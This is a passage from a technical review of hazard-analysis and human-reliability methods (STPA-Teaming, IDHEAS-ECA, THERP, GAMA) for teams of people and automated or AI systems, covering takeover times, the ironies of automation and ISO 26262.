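| Mutually closing control loops | One member supplies an action or information that another needs for control | A deckhand stops reporting the distance to the quay |
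| Shared authority | Several members can control the same thing | The operator and the automation both command the engines |
| Transfer of authority | Control passes from one member to another | The automation lets go before the operator is ready |
| Dynamic authority | What a member may do changes during operation | The operator can steer but cannot yet reverse the engines |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The question of who directs whom has a changing answer | The automation overrides the operator close to the quay |
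| Dynamic membership | Members join or leave | A tug arrives, and nobody tells the automation |
| Dynamic connectivity | Communication links appear and disappear | The operator loses the video feed |

Suppose the automation releases the engines as soon as the operator presses "accept". The operator presses it to get access to the controls, expecting the automation to keep slowing the ship until the first manual command, so neither is braking. The button, the automation and the engines all work as designed, and the operator has followed the procedure. The cause is the combination of a transfer of authority and a mismatch between when it happens and when the operator expects it.

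The designers could make the automation keep control until the operator's first engine command, and make the engines accept commands from only one source at a time. The analyst then has to examine the new rule in the same way. An operator who knocks the lever by accident would now take control without realising it.

#### Crewed and uncrewed aircraft

In 2023, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found examples of all nine dynamics. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of these dynamics than systems in use. This suggests that designers are planning more complicated teamwork than analysts are used to, although the sample was not representative.

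In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Kopeikin then applied STPA-Teaming to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Neogi and colleagues describe this line of work as focusing on how a pilot and drones carry out shared mission tasks. They explain that linking unsafe combinations to the nine dynamics exposed causes that nobody had systematically considered before and that a more abstract description would have hidden.

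This is encouraging, but Kopeikin both developed the method and carried out the new analysis. A second look at any system is also likely to reveal something new, whatever the method. A fairer test would have several independent teams analyze the same system for the same amount of time, some using STPA-Teaming and others using standard STPA, and compare their findings.

### Tracing failures through paired decision loops

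STPA focuses on commands, but a machine that only gives advice can also lead a person into a dangerous decision. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (December 2025), Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn of the company Synoptix present a method that starts from the information passing between a person and a machine. They describe each as running a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of what it has observed), deciding and acting. The two loops may run at very different speeds. LaMonica and colleagues drew such paired loops in 2022, and the new paper adds a procedure for finding failures in them.

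The analyst draws the activities of the person and the machine side by side and marks every point where one passes information to the other. For each exchange, the analyst goes through a general list of possible failures and adapts the relevant ones to the application. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Two of the general lists, which the researchers call lenses, apply when a machine gives information to a person. One covers the machine's output, with questions about six properties:

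- Accuracy is how often the output is acceptable.
- Bias is any persistent pattern in the unacceptable outputs.
- Variability is how much the output changes when the input stays the same.
- Stability is how well the output holds steady when the input changes slightly.
- Uncertainty concerns how the machine handles doubtful inputs and reports its own confidence.
- Robustness is how well the machine copes at or just beyond the edge of the conditions its designers planned for.

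The other list asks whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, or instead misuses, abuses or ignores it.

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented airport, where an AI advises air traffic controllers on the landing order. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and both the AI and the controller work out where to fit it in. A real incident inspired the example. In December 2023, a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to bring in an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency.

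The controller observes the AI's decision, and this exchange can fail in several ways. The recommended order might keep changing, the controller might not understand it, or understanding it might take too long. The researchers trace the second failure, an incomprehensible recommendation, in both directions.

As a consequence, the controller has to choose between the recommendation and their own plan. Time spent puzzling over the recommendation cancels the benefit of having it. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the AI, or may accept its advice without understanding it. The cause might be traffic at the edge of the conditions the AI was built for, or small changes in the input that keep reshuffling the landing order.

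The forward trace is particularly useful because it includes what the controller learns from repeated failures. A standard list of unsafe control actions describes single occasions, so it might include "the controller ignores a good recommendation" but not that the controller learned to ignore recommendations after weeks of confusing ones.

Tracing also shows where to intervene. The researchers note that an unstable output does less damage if the next stage has hysteresis, meaning that it responds only to a large enough change. At the airport, designers could keep the current landing order unless a new one is better by a set margin. They would need an exception for emergencies, because the rule could delay an aircraft short of fuel. Other suggested remedies are warnings when conditions approach the edge of what the AI can handle, better training, and checks for unusual patterns in how controllers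 accept or reject advice.

Larwood and colleagues say the method is not exhaustive, and they offer no fixed procedure for tracing. They demonstrate the method only on an invented system, so the example shows how to use it but not how many real hazards it would find.

### Predicting pilots' errors one at a time

GAMA's predictive human error analysis starts from a mistake by the crew. Specialists in human factors, flying, system design and safety break the crew's work into tasks and compare each task with a list of possible errors. An example list from GAMA has eleven entries, including failing to do the task, doing it too early or too late, doing too much or too little, using the wrong control and misreading information. When setting the flaps, an "incomplete" error might be moving the lever one position instead of two.

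The team describes what would happen after each error before giving the two ratings. GAMA limits which mitigations can lower the second rating. An interlock that stops the landing gear from retracting on the ground can lower it because it blocks the effect of the error. An alert that lets the crew notice the mistake can too, provided they have time to correct it. A guard over a switch cannot, because it makes the error less likely but doesn't limit the harm if the error happens.

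GAMA recommends accepting an error made in normal operation only if its severity after mitigation is major or lower. It sets no such limit for errors made while responding to an equipment failure, because the failure itself may already be hazardous, and a crew error cannot make the situation less severe.

This kind of analysis can find errors that simulator tests miss. Many errors are too rare to appear in a few sessions, and a test designed to provoke one may alert the pilots to it. The analysis also helps designers systematically examine ordinary actions, such as turning a knob the wrong way, that a search for equipment failures could easily overlook.

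However, GAMA recommends assessing a single crew error at a time, which makes combinations easy to miss. It also assumes that written procedures are correct and refers faulty ones to other specialists. In the ship's handover, the operator follows the procedure by pressing "accept" and then waits. An analyst could list the missing engine command as an omission, but would see the danger only after realising that the automation had already given up control. The method is therefore more useful for examining a person's tasks in detail after analysts have used STPA to examine how those tasks interact with the machine.

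### Which methods cover the operator

Analysts have many other methods to choose from. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, 2025) compares 15 of them for shore-based centres that monitor and control automated ships. It considers four sources of hazards: the data link, the operator's interface, the operator, and functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in equipment that has not failed. For example, a display may show an old position without a clear warning because nobody specified one.

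| Methods | Link and interface | Operator | Functional insufficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA, fault trees, HAZOP, Bayesian networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FMEA, event trees, FRAM | Yes | Yes | No |
| RBAT, Automation Risks | Yes | No | Yes |
| CRIOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHERPA, THERP, SLIM, Petro-HRA, APOA | No | Yes | No |

HAZOP is a review in which a team uses guide words to look for departures from the intended behaviour. Event trees trace what could follow an initial event, and Bayesian networks represent causes and their probabilities. The five methods in the last row focus on human error or human actions.

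According to the table, 13 of the 15 methods cover the operator, but this count includes methods that do so only through a later extension. Neurohr and colleagues did not assess how well any method covers a category. They call their comparison preliminary and base it on expert judgement. The table is most useful for ruling methods out. An analyst using SHERPA, for instance, would need another method for the data link.

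Users of RBAT, the European Maritime Safety Agency's tool, consider the operator's response time and workload when they judge whether the shore centre could rescue a ship. But Neurohr and colleagues mark RBAT as not covering hazards that come from the operator. If they are right, a team that relies on RBAT alone could examine the operator carefully as a safeguard and still overlook how the operator might cause an accident.

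The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is useful for studying recovery as well as failure. Analysts use it to model the everyday adjustments people make to their work, which usually lead to success but sometimes combine to cause an accident. For example, an experienced operator might slow a ship early whenever the video link seems unreliable. No procedure requires this, but a designer who automated the approach without knowing about the habit would remove a protection.

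Neurohr and colleagues recommend either a broad method with suitable extensions, such as STPA, or a combination of a technical and a human method, such as RBAT and FRAM. STPA seems the better starting point for a handover because the danger comes from how the two controllers' commands combine. Neurohr and colleagues also cite a review of automated-ship studies in which STPA was the only method that researchers had applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and shore.

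### Limits of the methods

All these methods depend heavily on the people who use them. Two teams may draw different control structures for the same ship, and a team without an experienced operator may not know which shortcuts operators take. Neogi and colleagues note that STPA-Teaming still relies on rules of thumb to find the causes of an unsafe combination.

Computers can check many combinations, but only within the model that analysts give them. A group at Iowa State University found that automated verification cannot establish safety if the design model leaves out a dangerous scenario. The group developed STPA+, a variant of STPA, to find such omissions before verification begins. Analysts use it to look for incorrect safety constraints, process models with too few constraints, and poorly designed controllers. This should reduce omissions, but Neogi and colleagues conclude that no process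 will find every hazard in a complex system operating in an open environment.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail randomly in the way that a probability calculation requires. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), an MIT thesis, makes a related criticism of the risk matrix used by the US Department of Defense: hazards that nobody can quantify may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Both are good reasons to search for hazards before estimating anything. But a team that finds 200 unsafe combinations and can afford to fix 20 needs to know which are more likely. Severity alone will not settle this. GAMA, for its part, tells manufacturers to assume that no validated method can reliably predict how often crews will make an error. (The next section examines attempts to do so.)

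There is also little evidence that using these methods reduces accidents. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more, in less time and at lower cost. In some cases there had been an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. That is a good result on a demanding test, but the claim comes from STPA's own developers, who cite presentations at MIT workshops on STPA for some of the comparisons.

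Even if the claim is entirely correct, it is only about how many scenarios analysts find. Designers may still ignore a finding or fix it badly, and a long list may distract them from the few entries that matter most. Until researchers measure the effect on safety, a completed STPA is good evidence that a developer has looked for unsafe combinations, but weak evidence that few remain. To measure that effect, they would need to follow similar projects that used different methods and compare their accidents or, since accidents are rare, their serious incidents.

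## Estimating the probability that the human fails

Human reliability analysis estimates the human error probability, which is the share of occasions on which a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions. Safety teams use these estimates to decide which hazards to deal with first and to check whether a human safeguard is strong enough for the hazard it guards against.

In most methods, the analyst breaks the task into parts, takes a base error probability for each and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure or a poor display. The analyst then allows for dependence, the degree to which one failure makes another more likely. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out this approach in 1983 in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), represents a task as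 a tree that branches into success and failure at each step.

### IDHEAS-ECA

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff in 2022, describes a newer method with eight steps. The analyst describes the accident scenario, defines the human action that could fail, and identifies the tasks essential to it, then decides which mental functions each task needs and which conditions would make those functions harder. The analyst then calculates the probability of a mistake and the probability of running out of time, combines the two, and examines the uncertainty and any dependence on other failures.

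The method recognises five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action, and coordination between teams. Each can fail separately. The conditions fall under 20 headings. Three of these set the base probability: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17, which include training, staffing and fatigue, raise it. For one function, the formula is:

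*P* = *P*(base) × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …] ÷ *R*

Each weight *w* is the error rate under a bad condition divided by the error rate without it. The analyst adds the amounts by which the weights exceed 1, instead of multiplying the weights, so conditions with weights of 3 and 2 make an error four times as likely. *R* allows for the chance that people correct their own mistake, and is normally 1, which means no allowance. Before raising it, the analyst has to show that the mistake is reversible, that something will reveal it, that somebody is assigned to look for it, and that enough time remains. The NRC also warns against counting the same protection twice, because the base figures come from people who were already checking their own or each other's work.

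In one of the NRC's worked examples, a reactor has lost the water supply to its steam generators, which normally carry away its heat. The crew must instead cool the reactor by opening relief valves to let coolant out and pumping fresh water in. If the crew fails, the analysis assumes damage to the reactor core. A single control-room crew does all the work, so coordination between teams does not apply.

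| Function | Reason for the base figure | Base | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Several signals compete for attention | 0.003 | None | 0.003 |
| Understanding | Lowest value the method allows | 0.001 | None | 0.001 |
| Decision-making | Lowest value the method allows | 0.001 | 1.2 for emotional stress | 0.0012 |
| Action | Procedure with many steps | 0.001 | 3 for time pressure | 0.003 |

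The crew succeeds only if all four functions succeed, so the probability of a mistake is 1 − (0.997 × 0.999 × 0.9988 × 0.997) = 0.0082, or about one in 120. The crew needs an estimated 8 to 11 minutes and has 18 to 22, so the risk of running out of time adds only 0.00005.

This result depends on some fine judgements. If the analyst decides that the procedure has "a few" steps instead of "many", the probability falls to 0.0055. Different assumptions about the time available can raise it to 0.012.

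The NRC compares its answer with one from SPAR-H, an older and simpler method that treats diagnosis and action separately and multiplies a base probability by a short list of factors. For the same crew action, the SPAR-H analysts start from 0.001, multiply by 10 because they judge the time barely adequate and by 2 for stress, and get 0.02. The two answers differ by a factor of only about 2.4, even though the IDHEAS-ECA analysts assumed the crew had about twice the time it needed.

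#### Where the numbers come from

The NRC's staff based the probabilities and weights on a database of human error studies as it stood in July 2019. They trusted records from nuclear plants most and laboratory experiments with students least, and filled the gaps by interpolation and judgement. Where research showed that a condition harms performance but provided no usable error rate, they entered a weight of 1.1 or 1.2 as a placeholder. All six staffing problems have a weight of 1.1 because data are lacking, so the resulting 10% increase in error probability for a shortage of key personnel is weak evidence of how much staffing matters.

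Some entries also overlap. An analyst who records a missing independent check as a staffing problem multiplies the probability of a detection failure by 1.1, while one who records it as a poor work practice multiplies it by 10. The NRC tells analysts to take care with similar entries, but two careful analysts could still choose differently here and get estimates that differ by a factor of about nine.

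### When the person has to catch the machine's error

Assessing a human-machine team requires the probability that the person misses a machine error, given that the error has occurred. If this probability is *q* and the machine gives a wrong output with probability *p*, then in *N* cases the machine makes about *Np* errors and the person misses about *Npq* of them. The probability that any one case ends in an uncorrected machine error is therefore *p* × *q*.

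Suppose *p* is 0.001. If the person misses one machine error in a hundred, *q* is 0.01 and the product *pq* is 0.00001, or 10 uncorrected errors in a million cases. If shared information or trust in the machine raises *q* to 0.5, the product is 0.0005, or 500 uncorrected errors in a million cases, which is fifty times as many even though the machine is just as reliable.

The formula holds whether or not the two failures are related, as long as *q* is the person's failure rate in cases where the machine was wrong. Analysts go wrong when they use the person's ordinary error rate instead. A controller who sequences aircraft alone might make a serious mistake one time in a hundred, but this figure can be used for *q* only if a bad recommendation doesn't change how likely the controller is to fail. If the software and the controller's display rely on the same faulty radar data, the controller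 may see nothing wrong.

In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, *q* was 0.35 even for physicians who had already found the right answer themselves. The figure does not apply to other work, but it is a good reason to question any safety case that assumes *q* is 0.01.

The two quantities can also move in opposite directions. In Wolfe's search experiment, making targets fifty times rarer raised the miss rate from 7% to 30% but cut the share of all images with a missed target from 3.5% to 0.3%. If supervisors behaved the same way, a fiftyfold drop in machine errors would reduce uncorrected errors about twelvefold. That is a large gain, but a developer who treated *q* as fixed would overstate it fourfold.

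Multiplying *p* by *q* counts only the machine errors that get through. It leaves out harmful interventions, in which the person changes a correct output, so it is not the team's total risk.

### THERP's dependence equations

THERP offers a way to estimate how much one failure raises the probability of the next. The analyst starts with *k*, the probability that a person fails the second task if the first has no influence on it, and then chooses one of five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five equations have the same form:

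*q* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The table applies the equations to the example above, with *k* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.001.

| Dependence | *a* | THERP's equation for *q* | *q* | *p* × *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.00015 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.0005 |
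| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

Swain and Guttmann developed these equations for linked human tasks, such as two steps that the same operator performs one after the other. Applying them to a person and a machine is an analogy. THERP analysts choose a level of dependence by how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time, and these criteria do not cover a person's trust in a machine.

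The analogy is still useful for comparing improvements. Under high dependence, training that makes the controller ten times better at working alone reduces *k* from 0.01 to 0.001, but reduces *q* only from 0.505 to 0.5005. A separate source of information that lowers the dependence from high to low would cut *q* to about 0.06, which is still six times the value under independence.

Yang and Park found no documented basis for the values of *a*. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

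Yang and Park have begun to estimate *a* from experiments in which students started up a simulated reactor. They counted how many participants failed one action, and how many of those also failed a later one. The eight pairs of actions they publish as examples have degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of about 14%. But in six of the eight, only one participant failed both actions. In one of the pairs rated at 100%, only one person failed the first action, and that person happened to fail the second as well. Every example also has at least one participant who failed both actions, and a pair with none would have had a dependence of zero.

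Their early analysis suggests that dependence is weaker when two actions use different parts of the display, which fits the idea that a person who checks a machine needs somewhere else to look. However, the six factors examined explain only about a third of the variation, and the analysis takes *k* from SPAR-H instead of measuring it. The results are a first step towards replacing THERP's values, but they are not ready for use in a safety case.

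The NRC has a newer dependency model in which the analyst asks how the first failure changes the context of later actions. It suits machine errors better than THERP's five levels because the analyst can treat the wrong output as one of the conditions the person faces. If a bad landing order comes with data that appear to support it, the controller's key information is misleading. IDHEAS-ECA gives a base probability of 0.3 for failing to understand a situation under that condition. This figure was not measured on people working with AI, but the analyst at least has to state how the machine's error affects the person.

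### The time test

A person who makes no mistake can still be too late. Analysts sometimes compare the average time that people need with the time available, and conclude that the action is feasible if the first is shorter. But both times vary, and slow responses matter more than average ones. IDHEAS-ECA therefore compares the two distributions and calculates the probability that the time required exceeds the time available:

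*P*(too late) = *P*(*T*required > *T*available)

In an example from the NRC, half the crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and is less than 35 minutes in 95% of cases. The table shows how the estimated probability that a crew runs out of time changes with the assumed shape of the distribution of time available.

| Assumption about the time available | Probability of being too late |
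|---|---|
| Always exactly 30 minutes | 0.00013 |
| Lognormal distribution | 0.0029 |
| Normal distribution | 0.0059 |
| Weibull distribution | 0.025 |

The highest estimate is almost 200 times the lowest, although the median time available hardly changes. The difference comes from the rare occasions when time is unusually short, and analysts usually know least about these.

The spread of crews' times matters just as much. For analysts with only one estimate, the NRC describes a standard spread, derived from control-room data, in which the 95th percentile is about 1.6 times the median. With that spread, a median of 20 minutes and a fixed limit of 30 minutes, about 7% of crews would be late. The NRC's software does not accept a single number for the time required, such as the four-second response that aircraft manufacturers assumed for every pilot.

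#### Driver takeover times

Researchers have measured takeover times, the time drivers need to resume control from an automated car, in many simulator experiments. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of just under three seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and slower when they were holding a phone or tablet. They were also faster when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, but most drivers on a real road would not have just practised.

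Averages also hide how slow some drivers are. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was roughly four and a half seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and six when they were reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, so these times show how people respond to a routine request, but not how the same people would respond in an emergency.

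Suppose a car gives 10 seconds' warning, and drivers' takeover times have a median of 5 seconds and a 95th percentile of 12. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, about 10% of drivers will take over too late. No plausible improvement in the drivers' judgement would make up for that. The designers would have to give an earlier warning or have the car stop safely by itself. For the warning in Tempe, the probability of responding too late was practically 1.

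A takeover only begins when the driver's hands touch the wheel. The NRC counts the time required until the plant reaches a safe condition, not until the operator turns the first switch. For a car, the equivalent is the time until the driver has steady control and understands the traffic. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over control. An analyst who counts only the time to the first touch could make a handover look far safer than it is.

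### How well predictions have matched real crews

Two large studies tested older methods against real operators. In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform in simulated nuclear accidents, and researchers then compared the predictions with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The NRC published the overall lessons in 2014. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) made a similar comparison with crews on a US plant's simulator.

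According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, the international study found that predictions were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another. The gap between calculated and experimental results was "close to three digits", or a factor approaching 1,000. Because the errors went in both directions, analysts cannot correct for them by making every estimate more cautious.

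The same paper attributes much of the disagreement to the analysts. The methods gave unclear guidance, so the depth of the analysis depended on the analyst's knowledge and experience. The NRC similarly concludes from benchmark studies that differences in how analysts describe the task and its context are an important source of different answers, whichever method they use. NRC staff developed the IDHEAS family of methods partly to improve the guidance. Better guidance may lead to closer predictions, but neither study tested IDHEAS-ECA, which came later.

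Experiments with 14 crews can reveal a task that people often fail, but they cannot confirm a failure probability of 0.001. Even if the true failure rate were 19%, all 14 crews would succeed about one time in twenty. Part of the gap between prediction and observation may therefore be due to chance, especially for the easier tasks. The very low probabilities that safety cases tend to rely on have hardly been tested.

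### Numbers for work with AI

Estimates for people who supervise AI have even less support. IDHEAS-ECA gives unclear division of work between human and automation a weight of 9 for carrying out an action, and hard-to-predict system behaviour a weight of 2 for understanding. It has no entry for how often people accept a plausible but wrong recommendation. AI models also usually change faster than a nuclear plant's valves and pumps, and a new version can change both *p* and *q* because it may make different mistakes and express them more persuasively.

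#### The socio-technical alignment proposal

Some researchers would add a new term to the risk calculation. In December 2025 Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, pointed out that the usual expression for risk lists scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences, and has no explicit place for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. They propose a variable called socio-technical alignment, or *STA*:

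*R* = *STA* × {(scenario, likelihood, consequence), …}

*STA* is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a value below 1 means good alignment reduces it, and a value above 1 means misalignment increases it. The variable has three components: technical (such as how clearly the AI's task and limits are explained), human (such as competence and trust) and organisational (such as safety culture and training). All three must be good for *STA* to fall below 1.

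Flehmig and colleagues use a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen as their case study. An AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The designers consider adding one component that monitors the AI and another that checks its input data. In a conventional calculation, both components reduce the number of missed warnings and so appear to reduce the risk. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the components could also increase the risk, for example if operators do not understand the monitor or if the monitor disagrees with the AI.

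They are right about the danger, but ordinary probabilities can express it. Suppose the AI misses 4% of dangerous leaks and the operators mishandle 5% of its warnings. The emergency shutdown must then handle 4% + (96% × 5%), or 8.8% of dangerous leaks. Now suppose the new components cut the AI's misses to 1%, but conflicting messages cause operators to mishandle 10% of warnings. The shutdown must then handle 1% + (99% × 10%), or 10.9%. The team performs worse even though the AI has improved, and explaining why requires no new variable.

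A single multiplier also doesn't show where the problem is. If *STA* multiplies the risk in the ordinary sense, even the worst misalignment can only double it, whereas dependence made the earlier example fifty times worse. An analyst who has already included poor training in the likelihood of a scenario could easily count it again in *STA*. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the existing expression can capture these effects indirectly, though analysts may then neglect them. They give no formula for combining the three components, and say that their case study is not a formal validation. For now, *STA* is more useful as a reminder to ask about training and organisation than as a number.

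#### Whether to use numbers at all

An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of several hundred can do harm, because readers tend to forget how uncertain it was once it is in a spreadsheet, and a developer who needs a low figure can usually find assumptions that produce one. GAMA's scepticism about predicting crews' error rates is reasonable given the evidence.

Even a rough estimate can show that an assumption about human reliability needs strong evidence, as it would have for MCAS. In the worst case, Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS implied that crews would fail to recover no more than once in 10,000 times. IDHEAS-ECA's lowest error probabilities, for a well-supervised crew under good conditions, are 0.0001 each for detection and action and 0.001 each for understanding and decision-making. Together they give about 0.0022, or 22 times the limit, before any credit for correcting mistakes.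 Conflicting information alone raises the base probability of misunderstanding to 0.1. These values come largely from other kinds of work, but even if 0.1 were a hundred times too high, the result would still be ten times the limit.

An assessment team that drops a hazard because it expects the operator to step in has in effect set *q*, the probability that the operator fails, to zero, even if it uses no numbers.

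Where data are scarce, an analyst can work backwards from the safety target. If the team may let through no more than one machine error in 100,000 cases, and the machine errs once in 1,000, then *q* must be no higher than 0.01. To show this with 95% confidence, people would have to catch about 300 representative machine errors without missing one. If they have caught 20 out of 20, *q* could still be as high as 0.14, and the team could be letting through 14 times as many errors as the target allows. The developer then needs either more evidence or a design that relies less on the person.

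## How the human's part changes as autonomy rises

A design that relies less on the person at the controls usually relies more on people elsewhere. A driverless car still needs engineers who decide how it should behave near a school bus, technicians who maintain its sensors, dispatchers who decide where and when it runs, and someone to help when its software cannot interpret a scene. A safety assessment of the car therefore has to cover these people in place of the driver.

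### Levels of autonomy

SAE publishes the best-known scale of automation, which has six levels for road vehicles. At Level 0 the driver does the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the driver has to watch the road all the time. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but has to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the car can stop safely by itself, but it drives itself only in restricted areas or conditions. Level 5 would remove those restrictions.

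As the level of automation rises, the driver loses some tasks and gains others. A Level 2 driver steers less than a Level 0 driver but must also judge whether the car is steering properly. A Level 3 driver no longer has to do that, but may have to go from reading a book to taking full control within seconds. At Level 4, someone outside the car handles any remaining questions.

Researchers in other fields often divide automation by the kind of work the machine does. A machine can gather information, analyse it, recommend a decision or carry the decision out, and how much it does can vary from stage to stage. A hospital system might diagnose a patient by itself and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor. The degree of automation is higher when the machine does more of the later stages, or when it leaves the person less say at any stage.

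A level of autonomy gives only a rough idea of the person's job. Neogi and colleagues give the example of electric aircraft that are hard to control as they change from flying on their wings to hovering. Designers proposed an automated hover mode, which could switch on by itself below a certain speed, control only how quickly the aircraft slows, or bring it to a hover. Each version gives the pilot something different to watch, and some could make it harder to know when to intervene.

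### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the work left to people can be harder than the work the machine took over. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators monitor temperatures, flows and pressures. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks that designers gave little thought to supporting.

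One task left to the operator is to take over when the automation cannot cope. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But operators who have spent months watching a machine have had little practice and lack a detailed picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency must act without that preparation.

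The other main task is monitoring. Bainbridge argued that people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and making operators keep a log does not ensure that they will, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

She also argued that even an attentive operator cannot check each of the computer's decisions as it is made, because designers install the computer to weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If designers chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it.

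Bainbridge did not conclude that designers should stop automating. Her recommendations depended on how fast a failure develops and how easily the plant can shut down:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically.
- If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the plant.
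- If there is a little more time, operators can use well-practised responses to gain time to think, but they need frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a slow leak can hide it until it is too large to control. She expected the most successful systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would have the fewest chances to learn on the job.

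Most of this is reasoning from a few studies, and the claim about half an hour is too sweeping, since how well people monitor depends heavily on the task. The argument about takeover does not depend on that claim, because it requires only that practice and recent knowledge help people in an emergency and that automation reduces both.

### What experiments have found

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should improve a team's results while the machine works and make them worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

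Several of these researchers had tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.29.

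The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. The averages were +0.68 and −0.90, which would support keeping people involved in choosing what to do. However, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 average is weak evidence. Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments.

A larger experiment has since found part of the same pattern. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports on 204 students who controlled simulated air traffic. For half the students, software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved such conflicts itself. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts.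 The students who had only highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster. A real controller's software would fail far less often than one time in five, so these students had more reason to stay alert than a real controller would.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found a different result when they tested professional crews of licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they handled failures no worse.

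Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation guided crews through a procedure and kept working throughout, while the failure was a valve that did not close. Crews might well cope better with a stuck valve if they have a working assistant. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, did not measure routine performance, and measured awareness by asking which readings were important, not what the readings were. However, the operators' own ratings suggested they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

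The objection about the valve is convincing, but it doesn't add to the original evidence, which covers little realistic work by experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for such work. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex system from experiments on levels of automation. An assessor should therefore treat the lumberjack effect as a reason to test what happens when the automation itself fails, with the people who will use it, not as a way to calculate the result.

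### Two standards that count on the person less

Some safety standards already require more of a machine when people can do less to correct it. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard in three ways. Severity (S) is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure (E) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. Controllability (C) is how easily the driver, or someone else nearby, could avoid the harm.

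The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A (least strict) to D (most strict). The table shows the levels for a hazard with the highest severity and exposure ratings, S3 and E4.

| Controllability | Share of people who can usually avoid the harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
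| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

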